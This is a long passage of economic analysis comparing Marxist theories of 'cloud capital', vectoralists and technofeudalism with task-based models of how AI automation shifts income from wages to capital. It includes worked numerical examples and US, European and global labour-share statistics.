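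Varoufakis thinks the new element is "cloud capital", meaning networked machines that produce a power to change people's behaviour. An ordinary machine makes something to sell. A voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa answers a user's questions and learns what she likes, and over time she comes to trust it. Then it recommends an electric bicycle and offers to order it. Amazon played no part in making the bicycle but keeps up to 40 per cent of the price, which Varoufakis calls cloud rent. He says the sale took place outside any market, because buyer and seller met only when an algorithm matched them. He compares amazon.com to Gosplan, the Soviet planning ministry.

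Morozov treats search results as a commodity that Google makes with its machines. Varoufakis can reply that Marx defined a commodity as something produced for exchange, and Google's users don't buy their search results. Google does sell the advertising space beside the results, as a television station sells advertising time during a football match. Varoufakis answers that a television can't hold a conversation with each viewer and adjust what it says.

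By his own reasoning, though, much of the AI industry is ordinary capitalism. He says a company that rents out server space or sells chatbot subscriptions supplies a commodity in the usual way. Most of what Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business sell fits that description. The term "cloud capital" better describes a shopping site or a social network. It would fit AI companies better if their assistants began choosing products for people and the companies charged the sellers.

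Amazon's 40 per cent is also partly payment for work. On a £500 bicycle it comes to £200, and if Amazon spends £80 on storing and delivering the bicycle, at most £120 is rent. Gosplan is also a poor comparison, because it fixed prices, while merchants on Amazon set their own. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2023 that Amazon penalises merchants who charge less elsewhere. If that is true, Amazon has a kind of market power that competition law was designed to address. American Affairs points out that supermarkets have long had similar power over their suppliers, and that French farmers protested about it in the 1960s.

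Varoufakis makes a good argument against theories that rest on stolen data. He says that if a law giving people full rights over their data would end the supposed new system, the transformation can't have been very deep. The same argument works against cloud rent. During the pandemic, several American cities capped the commissions that food-delivery apps could charge restaurants, often at 15 per cent. A similar cap on Amazon would cut its share of the bicycle's price from £200 to £75, and Amazon would still be a large company with employees, shareholders and competitors.

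### Where the surplus comes from

In *Capital is Dead—as in Freud's Dead Father?*, A. Kiarina Kordela of Macalester College accepts that Wark's vectoralists exist but regards them as the newest leading group within the capitalist class. Industrialists earlier replaced merchants as leaders of that class, and no one concluded that capitalism had ended. Kordela defines capital by Marx's formula M–C–M′, in which an owner spends money (M) on a commodity (C) and ends up with more money (M′). The formula applies whether the commodity is cotton or information. Marx counted companies that carried letters and telegrams as industry.

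Kordela also doubts that anyone can separate the owners of information from the owners of the means of production. She borrows an example from Hardt and Negri, in which a Ford factory in Brazil in the 1990s depended on computers and data in a way that a Detroit factory of the 1930s did not. The Brazilian factory's owner would seem to belong to both classes. This is a difficulty for Wark, since many companies now own the design, the data and the plant.

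Kordela's definition of capital is so broad that it covers a Venetian spice merchant in 1400 and a slave trader, since both turned money into more money. If capitalism requires nothing more, Wark is wrong by definition, whatever the vectoralists do. Marx's narrower definition requires free workers hired for wages, so it allows for a successor to capitalism, and whether one has emerged depends on what happens to wage work.

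Kordela treats some internet use as a new form of unpaid work. Someone who searches the web in the evening improves the search engine for free, and Kordela counts this as surplus labor, like the hours Marx's spinners worked for the owner after earning back their wages, except that it looks like leisure. But the searcher has no wage to measure the surplus against, and she gets an answer she wanted. Advertisers pay for her attention, but Marx's arithmetic provides no way to calculate how much of their money her searching produced.

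In *Vectors for Workers*, Matteo Pasquinelli (2025), a philosopher at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, revives an idea about machine design that Adam Smith sketched and the computing pioneer Charles Babbage developed. On this account, managers split a job into simple steps, and engineers then build a machine that imitates them. In the 1790s the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony divided the calculation of logarithm tables in this way, so that most of his staff needed only to add and subtract. Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do their work.

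Babbage noticed that dividing a job also makes it cheaper, even before any machine is introduced. Suppose a report takes ten hours, and two of them need an expert who costs £50 an hour. If the expert does everything, the report costs £500. If an assistant on £15 an hour does the other eight hours, it costs £220. By dividing the job, the employer learns which hours are expensive and which are easy to hand over.

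Nobody has to write down the steps of a task for a language model, because training finds the patterns in a huge number of examples of finished work. Pasquinelli calls this the automation of automation. He uses Wark's term for the owners of AI platforms, but places them in a history of capital and labour that goes back to the first factories. In his view, AI companies earn a rent on the collective knowledge that their models contain, and this rent is overtaking the income from patents and copyrights. Wark and Pasquinelli largely agree about who collects the money, but differ over whether the past forty years broke with industrial capitalism or continued its oldest practice of studying how people work and building the result into machines.

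### Whether the hackers are still a class

Pasquinelli thinks the hacker was a short-lived utopian figure. Start-up culture absorbed many of the programmers of the 1980s and 1990s, and the typical new worker of the following decades was the "turker", who did small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Turkers labelled the pictures in ImageNet, which researchers used to train some of the first successful image-recognition systems. Pasquinelli says that skilled workers are now in a similar position, and that many have to buy tokens from an AI company to do their jobs, and so pay to automate part of their own work.

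Nunes argues that the hacker class no longer exists, for nearly the opposite reason. Almost everyone now produces metadata that companies can use, so almost everyone makes new information, and a class that includes everybody has no particular interest to defend. He would keep the hack as something people do but drop the hacker as an identity. He advises looking for ways of acting that leave nothing for the vector to record, though it is hard to see how anyone who needs a phone and a bank account could do this.

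The divided interests that Wark saw among hackers also show up in arguments over AI. A law requiring AI companies to pay for training data would bring money to novelists but raise costs for a programmer who uses AI all day, and a biologist might object because she wants scientific papers to be free for machines to read. Steven finds that Wark's "hacker" often describes a professional lifestyle more than an economic position. But he also notes that many hackers have insecure, badly paid work, and hopes they could help link other groups of poor and precarious people. As Drumm says, Wark claimed only that hackers exist, not that they would lead a revolution.

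A class in the Marxist sense can exist even if its members have divided interests. Automation is a more serious threat to Wark's scheme, because it could remove the hackers' place in production. Hackers matter in her scheme because vectoralists need new information and can't produce it themselves, but models now write software, advertisements and mathematical proofs. The employment figures for programmers, which a later section examines, don't fully measure this change, since companies could keep their staff and still need each of them less.

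A furniture company might pay a designer £60,000 a year for 40 chair designs, one of which sells well. If a model can draw 4,000 designs for £400, the company no longer has to wait for her ideas. It still needs someone to pick the design that people will buy, and she may be good at that. But her bargaining power now depends on her judgement, which the company can try to replace with sales data.

In Wark's scheme, a hacker's product has to be something a company can own, and the law complicates this. In 2025 a US appeals court held that a work made by a machine alone can't have copyright, since the law requires a human author. A furniture company that replaced its designers with AI might therefore find that competitors could copy its chairs freely. It would have a reason to keep at least some people in the process, or to rely on secrecy, speed and its hold over customers. Owning the vector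 would then matter more to the owners of information than owning the design, and Wark had already moved in this direction by 2019.

Pasquinelli expects another limit on replacing people. Models trained repeatedly on other models' output can lose quality, which researchers call model collapse, so he argues that companies will keep needing fresh material from people. Experiments show this effect when each model learns indiscriminately from the one before. Language models have continued to improve since his lecture, however, so he goes too far in saying that they are already struggling because of it. Developers filter their data and train models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as writing code that runs. Human work probably remains most valuable where automatic checks aren't possible, such as judging which chair people will like.

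If vectoralists learned to do without hackers, Wark's third pair of classes would be reduced to a ruling class with no opposing class, which her scheme doesn't allow for. A Marxist like Morozov can explain an automated company more easily, because the company draws on surplus value produced by workers elsewhere, but this explanation holds only as long as those workers exist.

### AI as an outlet for surplus capital

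That last problem is central to another Marxist reading, which explains the AI boom by the state of the whole economy. Elliot Goodell Ugalde, a doctoral student at Queen's University in Ontario, presents it in *Beyond techno-feudalism* (*Capital and Class*, 2026). He builds on the American Marxists Paul Baran and Paul Sweezy, who argued in the 1960s that giant companies earn more than they can profitably invest. In their view, the economy stagnates unless the surplus is absorbed elsewhere, such as in advertising, military spending or finance.

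As Queen's University summarises his argument, AI absorbs surplus money in several ways. It supports consumption and an enlarged sales effort. It also creates demand for investment goods because companies need somewhere to put their capital, whether or not they have found a use for the result. The spending piles up in one narrow part of the economy. Timcke, who also treats the boom as a response to a crisis in capitalism, gives a sense of how narrow. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, about 83 per cent of the world total. (Private figures understate China's effort, because much of its investment comes from the state.)

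Goodell Ugalde distinguishes the mass of profit from its rate. A company that earns £20 on £100 and later £45 on £300 has more profit, but its rate has fallen from 20 per cent to 15. He thinks AI will push the rate down further by replacing labour. If the second firm in the earlier example also automates, both firms spend £90 on machines and materials and £10 on wages. Total surplus drops from £60 to £20, and the average profit rate from 30 per cent to 10. The rate would stay at 30 per cent only if each pound of wages now yielded three pounds of surplus. Marx knew that machines could raise the yield, for instance by lowering the price of the goods workers buy, so even in his theory the fall isn't certain. Economists who count machines as productive in their own right see no reason to expect a fall.

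The argument about surplus money doesn't depend on that theory of value. In a report published by Queen's University in March 2026, Goodell Ugalde compares the boom with the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s, and adds that tariffs now make it harder for surplus capital to move into foreign markets. He expects the boom to end in falling asset values and fewer, larger owners, but not in a new economic system. The telecoms companies of the dot-com years laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and several went bankrupt. Other companies bought their cables cheaply, and within a few years the cables were carrying online video.

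The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue weakens the claim that investment has outpaced use, but a crash is still possible. Investors lost fortunes in 2000 even though people wanted the internet. Durand also argues that payments to technology companies leave other industries with too little profit to invest, while Goodell Ugalde argues that a lack of good investments elsewhere sends money into technology. Goodell Ugalde's account fits the record better because the long decline in investment began decades before the platforms existed, although both effects could be operating now.

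### What would tell the positions apart

Much of the dispute is over terminology, and no observation can settle whether to call a very powerful capitalist a vectoralist. But the positions do lead to different predictions.

| Position | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Wark: vectoralists dominate other owners | Owners of designs, brands and data set the terms for factory owners, including factories that are hard to replace |
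| Morozov: ordinary capitalist competition | High margins attract rivals, and then prices and margins fall |
| Durand and Varoufakis: technofeudalism | Platform fees stay high for decades while profits and investment shrink in other industries |
| Goodell Ugalde: monopoly capital | AI assets lose much of their value in a crash, and fewer companies own them afterwards |
| Pal and Harris: imperial rivalry | In a conflict, governments decide where chips, cables and data may go |

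Several of these accounts could be true at once in different industries. Falling prices for AI models fit Morozov's expectation, and Apple's commission fits Durand's. Nvidia's loss of its Chinese sales fits Pal and Harris's account, because American export controls and Chinese policy caused it. Nobody can check the prediction of a crash until one comes. A crash would also test Wark's thesis. If Wark is right, a company that rents its data centres on short contracts should survive better than one that owns them or is committed to paying for them for years.

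The best evidence for now comes from the supply chain. Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles most iPhones, keeps about 6 per cent of its sales revenue after production costs. Apple, which owns the design and the brand, keeps about 46 per cent. Wark would expect this gap. But TSMC also manufactures other companies' designs, including Apple's, and it keeps about 60 per cent.

Foxconn and TSMC differ mainly in how many competitors could take over their work. Several companies can assemble phones, and Apple has moved some of that work to India and to other contractors, but it can't easily do the same with its most advanced chips. Foxconn's position therefore supports Wark, while TSMC's doesn't. If Samsung or Intel caught up, TSMC's margin would probably fall towards Foxconn's, and Apple and Nvidia could collect much of the difference.

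## How automation moves income from wages to capital

Apple, Foxconn and TSMC divide what is left after each has paid its workers, and AI could change how much is left. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain how with a model in which an economy's output combines many tasks, each done by either people or machines. Economists with very different expectations of AI use versions of this model, which makes it easier to see where they disagree.

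### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

A hospital's output depends on booking appointments, reading scans, changing dressings and hundreds of other tasks. When both a machine and a person can do a task, the hospital uses whichever is cheaper. Economists write I for the fraction of tasks that machines do, and define automation as an increase in I.

Suppose a clerk costs a hospital £10 for each batch of bookings, and a program can do the same batch for £9.90. If the hospital switches, its wage bill falls by £10 but it saves only 10p. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this loss of work to machines the displacement effect. If the program costs £1 per batch, the displacement is the same size, but the hospital has £9 to spend on something else, and some of that will go to nurses. This productivity effect raises demand for the work that people still do. A machine that is barely cheaper than the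 worker it replaces is the worst kind for wages, because it displaces people without making anyone much richer. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies".

People also acquire new tasks. Hospitals now employ staff to maintain scanners and protect computer records, work that did not exist in 1900. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the creation of such tasks reinstatement and argue that it always raises the labour share. They attribute slower employment growth in recent decades to weaker reinstatement, slower productivity growth and faster displacement, especially in manufacturing. According to the summary in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, then were about half as numerous until 2017.

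### Fixed spending on each task

In the simplest version of the model, a fixed fraction of income goes to each task, whatever the task costs. If bookings become half as expensive, people use twice as many. Economists call this an elasticity of substitution of one, where the elasticity measures how easily one task can replace another. The labour share is then 1 − I, the fraction of tasks that people do.

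If I rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the labour share falls from 60 to 50 per cent. The average wage is output per worker multiplied by the labour share, so it can still rise, but only if output per worker grows by more than 20 per cent. If output per worker starts at £100, the wage starts at £60. The wage falls to £55 if automation raises output per worker to £110, and rises to £65 if automation raises it to £130.

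*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) still uses this version. It treats a change in I as the net result of automation and new tasks, and holds machine productivity fixed as I rises. This isolates displacement, but machines also get better and cheaper at tasks they already do, which matters a great deal over decades.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines did about 33 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. With an elasticity of one, the labour share would have fallen from 67 per cent to 19 per cent. By their figures, it fell from 65 per cent to 58 per cent. Their task estimate is rough because it comes from querying ChatGPT's research tool, and they call it a "heroic measurement". But even if automation had gone at half that rate, an elasticity of one would imply a labour share of about 36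 per cent in 2023.

### Tasks that depend on each other

Jones and Tonetti explain the mismatch by treating tasks as complements. A hospital with free, instant bookings still needs somebody to change dressings, and it can't make up for a shortage of nurses by booking more appointments. The elasticity is then below one. If its value is s, the labour share becomes

(1 − I)^(1/s) × (L/Y)^((s − 1)/s)

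where L is the number of workers and Y is output. When s is one, the second term drops out and leaves 1 − I. When s is 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use, the formula simplifies to (1 − I)² × Y/L. Suppose also that one worker or one machine can produce one unit of any task it is able to do. With K machines, output is then 1 ÷ (I²/K + (1 − I)²/L).

The table follows one worker through two changes.

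| | Machines (K) | Fraction of tasks machines do (I) | Output | Labour share | Wage | Income of machine owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| More machines | 4 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 80% | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| More automation | 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 20% | 1 | 4 |

In the second row, the economy has four times as many machines, but they can still do only half the tasks. Human work becomes scarce relative to machine work, so the wage rises from 1 to 2.56. The owners of the machines earn less in total than they did with a quarter as many.

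The worker now costs sixteen times as much as a machine, which rents for 0.16, so automating another human task would be very profitable. In the third row, a machine has taken over one more task. Output rises by more than half, the wage falls back to 1, and the owners' income rises more than sixfold. Better machines therefore raise the labour share, while wider automation lowers it. These effects nearly cancelled out over the seventy years that Jones and Tonetti study.

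Most studies of how easily machines replace workers support an elasticity below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of the literature with an average of 0.3, and add that the elasticity between tasks can't be higher than the elasticity between capital and labour, which these studies measure. Korinek and colleagues note that some estimates based on occupations are above one, so the question is still open. But the income share of computers fits well with an elasticity below one. Chips have become vastly more powerful since the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent.

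### Whether any bottleneck stays human

A bottleneck, which Jones and Tonetti call a "weak link", is a task that limits everything else. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

With Tonetti, he calculates how much output would rise if machines did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − a))^(s/(1 − s)), where a is the share of income those tasks now account for. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output, so making it free and unlimited would add about 2 per cent if s is 0.5. Doing the same for all office work, which they put at a third of the economy, would add 18 per cent if s is 0.3 and 50 per cent if s is 0.5. If s were 0.75, output would more than triple.

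The gain would be larger if the replaced office workers, who are idle in this calculation, moved to the remaining jobs. The calculation also implies that the owners of the AI would earn nothing from it, because in a competitive market nobody pays for something unlimited. The third of income that had gone to office work would instead pass to whoever did the remaining work.

In the worked example, wages depend heavily on whether machines can do the last few tasks. Suppose the number of machines grows from 4 to 16. If machines still cannot do a fifth of the tasks, output is 12.5, the labour share recovers to 50 per cent and the wage rises to 6.25. If machines can do every task, they are interchangeable with workers, and the 16 machines and one worker produce 17. Output is higher than in the first case, but the wage stays at 1 and the labour share falls to about 6 per cent.

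Jones and Tonetti run a fuller version of the same comparison. If people keep 3 per cent of tasks permanently, the capital share eventually falls to zero. If machines take over every task, it rises to 100 per cent. If the share of tasks done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, the capital share settles at about 36 per cent. Assuming that machines keep improving at their historical pace, economic growth follows practically the same path in all three cases for about 75 years. A steady economy in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about which case the world is in.

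The pace is disputed. If automation follows its historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent above their old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task stays human. Nobody expects literally infinite income; the result means that nothing in the model limits growth any longer. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to bottlenecks, which economists regard as serious constraints on growth. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, expects automation to come sooner than Jones allows, and so expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 (*weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026).

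Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work include helping a person with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. Such tasks are clearly beyond the AI of 2026, but that doesn't show they always will be. A model fitted to the tasks machines have already taken over provides very little evidence about the remaining ones.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives one reason to doubt that bottlenecks will last. In its model, machines get better at a task as relevant data accumulate. The paper proves that if the useful data for every task eventually grow in step, machines improve without limit at all tasks and workers can't keep a lasting share of income. This result depends on data for one task helping with the others, which is more plausible for drafting contracts and drafting letters than for drafting letters and changing a patient's dressings.

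### A race between automation and machines

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh model an economy where machines automate tasks in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task people can. In their model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital. If automation is slow enough, people always have tasks to move on to, and wages may rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse.

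Wages may also fall long before that. In the worked example, the wage dropped from 2.56 to 1 when machines went from doing half the tasks to four-fifths, because the economy had only four machines to spread over them. With sixteen machines, the same automation would have raised the wage to 6.25. Korinek and Suh also consider resources in fixed supply, such as Ricardo's good land. If these resources hold back growth, wages may fall further.

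In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute, and that compute keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality or, he suggests, possibly academic economics, can stay the same size without limiting growth.

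In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. If a fixed number of people kept doing some of it, the rest of the economy would outgrow them, and automating their tasks would become profitable too. Nobody's wage can then exceed the cost of the compute that would do the same job. Suppose an extra hour on a chip adds £2 to output, and an AI needs ten of those hours to match one hour of an accountant's work. The accountant earns £20 an hour. If the economy then acquires a thousand times as many chips, output grows roughly a thousandfold and she still earns £20. A potter whose work nobody has automated earns less than the compute to replace her would cost, since otherwise someone would have automated it. The labour share falls towards zero, although nobody's pay need fall.

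Restrepo concludes that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as before, because a group of workers could always cut themselves off and produce things in the old way. He admits that the argument weakens if they would have to compete with the machines for land or energy.

Restrepo's comparison also starts from an economy with no compute. In the worked example, a worker without machines produces 1 and a worker in the fully automated economy earns 1, so his guarantee holds. In between, when machines were plentiful but could do only half the tasks, the same worker earned 2.56. The guarantee is therefore compatible with a 61 per cent pay cut for someone who already works alongside machines, as nearly everyone in a rich country does. The choice of starting point probably explains much of the difference between Restrepo's gain and Korinek and Suh's collapse.

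He describes two paths to this outcome. If compute is scarce, AI can do a job before anyone can afford to use it widely, so workers move gradually to other tasks while total wages rise. If know-how is scarce instead, firms already have spare chips, and a new method can take over a task as soon as it works. Wages in that trade may then drop suddenly, while people whose tasks AI can't yet do earn a large premium. The 2026 shortage of cloud capacity looks more like the gradual path, but falling prices for a given standard of AI make the sudden one possible in particular occupations.

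### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues apply the task model to the next few years. The Anthropic Institute published their paper, and Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, so an AI company has ties to two of the main works in this debate. They present three scenarios without assigning probabilities. They define "cognitive" workers as managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, and treat everyone else's tasks as ones that AI cannot do. Percentage changes are relative to an economy without AI.

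| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

The middle column shows how the labour share changes. People use AI for 12 per cent of tasks, and it replaces the worker outright in three-quarters of those, or 9 per cent of all tasks. New tasks make up for a quarter of that loss, so about 7 per cent of the wage bill, or 4 points of national income, moves to capital. Human tasks become more expensive relative to automated ones, and because tasks are complements, this raises the labour share by about one point. But machines are also in short supply, so their owners charge more, which lowers the labour share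 by roughly one point. It ends up near 56 per cent.

In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income is 45 per cent instead of 60 per cent, but the economy is so much larger that total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. The owners of capital receive all the extra income. Cognitive workers' total pay is 31 per cent lower, and other workers' total pay is higher by nearly the same amount of money.

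To reach 30 per cent by 2030, AI's share of tasks would have to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years, from an assumed 1.4 per cent in mid-2026. That would be very fast for any technology. But the growth of Anthropic's revenue in 2026 suggests that the scenario isn't fanciful, though revenue is only a rough guide to how many tasks AI does.

The results depend heavily on how quickly the economy can add machines. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 per cent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3 per cent. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is then 9.7 per cent higher than without AI. If the same price rise increased supply by only 1 per cent, the average wage would be 9.2 per cent lower. If investors supplied any amount of capital at the old price, the average wage would be 30 per cent higher, because competition would keep machine owners' returns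 at their usual level and the remaining gains would go to workers.

Automation may help to fund further automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models "artificial labour", which does the work of a person but which people accumulate and own like any other capital. When artificial labour displaces workers, income moves from wages to owners, which affects saving and therefore how fast the stock of artificial labour grows. Workers can't accumulate their own labour in this way, so they are at a disadvantage in such an economy unless they own some of the machines.

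### Why robots matter

In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers lose ground, while pay for electricians and care workers rises by a third. This result depends on the explicit assumption that robotics does not advance rapidly, and the scenarios stop in 2030 largely because of that assumption.

AI without robots can draft a care plan but can't lift a patient. However good the software becomes, physical tasks remain bottlenecks, and the people who do them become more valuable. Some displaced office workers can move into those jobs, though Korinek and colleagues expect this to be slow and painful, with unemployment among cognitive workers reaching 17.9 per cent in the extreme case. If robots learn the physical tasks as well, displaced workers can no longer turn to those jobs. Suppose the last fifth of tasks in the worked example are physical. With sixteen machines, the wage is 6.25 if robots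 can't do those tasks and 1 if they can.

Restrepo's result also depends on robots, because he assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a job requires and counts the energy and hardware as part of compute. That is reasonable for a theory of the long run, but it obscures the slowest step, building the robots. A company can copy a trained model onto another chip in minutes, but a manufacturer has to build each robot from motors, magnets and sensors. Data on physical work are also scarce, so machines will probably take over that work more slowly than office work.

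### Owners who lose their customers

Most of these models assume that someone will always buy what the machines make. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) drops the assumption that everybody buys the same mixture of goods. In its model, people buy necessities first and add luxuries as their incomes allow. Each good has one owner, whose proprietary mass-production method costs less per unit but needs a fixed team of skilled staff, which AI replaces.

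Suppose, as a simple example, that there are twenty goods at £10 each. An unskilled worker earns £100 and buys the first ten, while a skilled worker earns £200 and buys all twenty. After AI makes skills worthless, everyone earns £100. The owners of the first ten goods keep all their customers and no longer pay skilled wages, so their profits rise. The owners of the other ten lose nearly everyone who could afford their products.

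A luxury producer in this position might want to restrict AI or support a tax on profits that pays every worker a basic income, set just high enough for people to buy its product. Producers of necessities would prefer no such tax. Saint-Paul's model exaggerates the effect because it assumes owners are too few for their own spending to matter, while in reality rich people buy a great deal and companies buy from each other. Even so, capital as a whole could gain from AI while many of its owners lose.

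### Task shares and bargaining power

Wark explains labour's losses differently. In her account, information technology let a carmaker move work away from a striking plant, and power passed to whoever owned the network. No machine has to take over a task for this to happen. Suppose a company's factory adds £10 million a year to the value of its materials and pays £6 million of it in wages. The owner could cut wages to £5 million by buying machines that do some of the work, or by threatening to move production abroad unless the workers accept less. Either would cut the labour share from 60 per cent to 50, as in the simplest version of the task model, but after the threat everyone is still doing the same job.

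The task model in its usual form leaves out that threat. It assumes that firms compete for workers and that each worker earns what her last hour adds to output, so workers have no bargaining power to lose. The difference matters because a union may win back pay that workers lost to a threat, but it will struggle to win back a task that a machine does for a tenth of the price.

Restrepo's ceiling on wages brings the two accounts closer. An accountant can't earn more than the cost of the compute that would replace her, just as Wark's car worker can't earn much more than it would cost to move his job elsewhere. In each case the employer's next-best option limits the wage, even if the employer never uses it. AI that could do a job may therefore weaken the worker's bargaining position before any automation appears in the figures. The task model as Restrepo uses it leaves out this effect, because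 wages fall only when firms start to automate the task.

Wark also asks which owners collect the income, while Korinek and colleagues treat chips, lorries and office blocks as a single kind of capital. In their results, owners earn more than the usual return only because machines are slow to arrive. Some of that delay is physical, since a chip factory takes years to build. Some of it comes from patents, secrecy and the difficulty of switching away from Nvidia's software, and through these, control of what Wark calls the vector directly affects wages. If competitors could copy Nvidia's chips freely and factories could keep up, machines would be cheaper and more plentiful, and by the extreme scenario's arithmetic, workers would get more of the gain.

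## What the national accounts show about labour and capital

The task model predicts that workers' share of income will fall if machines take over tasks faster than people find new ones. In the United States that share is at a record low. Employees received 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that this will probably be the first year since records began in 1929 that they receive less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* puts the official labour share for the previous quarter about three points higher. The gap arises mainly because the two measures differ in whose income counts as pay and what it is divided by.

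### Whose income counts as pay

Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, applies these decisions to the American accounts for 2019. Output was $21.5 trillion, of which employees received $11.4 trillion in pay and benefits. Another $1.6 trillion went to people who run unincorporated businesses, such as Uber drivers. Part of a driver's income pays for her time and part for the use of her car, but the tax office sees only the total. Sales taxes and similar charges, less subsidies, came to about $1.5 trillion, which belongs to neither workers nor owners. The table shows how much labour's share for 2019 depends on these choices.

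| Method | Labour share in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Employees' pay divided by total output | 53% |
| Leave out taxes, and count self-employed income as capital income | 57% |
| Leave out taxes, and split self-employed income in the same proportions as other income | 62% |
| Leave out taxes, and count self-employed income as pay | 65% |
| As in the third row, after subtracting depreciation | 76% |

Karabarbounis prefers the third method. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly wage as employees, and it leaves out farms, government and owner-occupied housing. The choice of method affects the trend in the labour share as well as its level. Between 1946 and 2022 the American labour share fell by about 6.5 percentage points under Karabarbounis's preferred method and by 9.3 under one close to the Bureau's.

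Subtracting depreciation makes the biggest difference to the measured labour share. Computers and software go out of date faster than buildings, so as companies buy more of them, a larger part of income is spent on replacing equipment. This lowers the gross labour share even if the owners have no more to spend. AI data centres will add to the effect, because their servers need replacing often. Karabarbounis still uses the gross measure, because depreciation is an estimate and a real cost of production.

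American accounts count many share options as pay once employees exercise them, but miss some of what staff gain from owning part of the company. Andrea Eisfeldt, Antonio Falato and Mindy Xiaolan estimated in *Human Capitalists* (2023) that counting all such pay would remove more than 60 per cent of the fall in the labour share since the 1980s. Most of this pay goes to highly skilled staff, whom Wark describes as an elite that vectoralists pay in shares to keep on their side. Official figures may therefore exaggerate what staff as a whole have lost and hide how much the best-paid have gained.

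### The United States, Europe and the world

The official American series for workers' share of output begins in 1947 and peaked at 66.2 per cent in late 1960, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, gives 63.9 per cent for early 2000 and 53.7 per cent for early 2026. The share fell to 52.8 per cent in the next quarter. If workers received the same share of today's output as they did in early 2000, their pay would be 21 per cent higher.

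The decline was uneven. The share dropped in the early 1980s and early 1990s but recovered each time. On his blog Conversable Economist (2024), Timothy Taylor recalls expecting another recovery after the drop of the early 2000s, but it never came.

The labour share fell earlier in Europe than in the United States, and then levelled off. *Understanding the Transatlantic Divide in Labor Income Shares* (Bergholt, Furlanetto and colleagues, 2026) estimates a common trend for Germany, France, Italy and Spain from annual data for 1960 to 2023. The trend was roughly level until 1980, fell by 10 per cent (about six percentage points) between 1980 and 2000, and has hardly moved since. The American trend was level until 2000 and then fell by about 5 per cent.

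Europe's labour share appears to have held up in more recent figures. The European Central Bank cited forecasts that pay per employee would grow by 4.0 per cent in 2025 and 3.2 per cent in 2026. Prices rose by about 2 per cent in 2025 and output per worker by less than 1 per cent, so the labour share probably increased a little that year.

The UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities* puts the global labour share at 53.0 per cent of output in 2015 and 52.6 per cent in 2025. It values the loss at $196 per worker each year, adjusted for price differences between countries. The share fell fastest in 2023, when wages lagged behind inflation, and has partly recovered, mainly in Europe and North America. However, American figures for 2026 indicate a fall.

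The fall is larger over a longer period, at 6.7 percentage points in the median country between 1980 and 2019, according to Karabarbounis, though he has data back to 1980 for only 27 countries. Among the 16 largest economies, the labour share rose only in Brazil, Russia and Britain. Britain's rise is hard to explain if weaker unions caused the decline elsewhere, because Britain passed laws restricting unions in the 1980s.

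Economists have proposed many explanations for the fall in labour's share of income. *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2021) argues that the published estimates add up to many times the actual fall. Many of them overlap, and few address who owns the capital that gained.

### Cheaper machines

In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman proposed that cheaper machinery had reduced labour's share of income worldwide. Using accounts for 59 countries from 1975 to 2012, they found that the share tended to fall most where the price of machinery had fallen most relative to that of consumer goods. From this they estimated that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is about 1.25. When the elasticity is above one, companies respond to cheaper machines by buying so many more that their spending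 on machines rises relative to wages.

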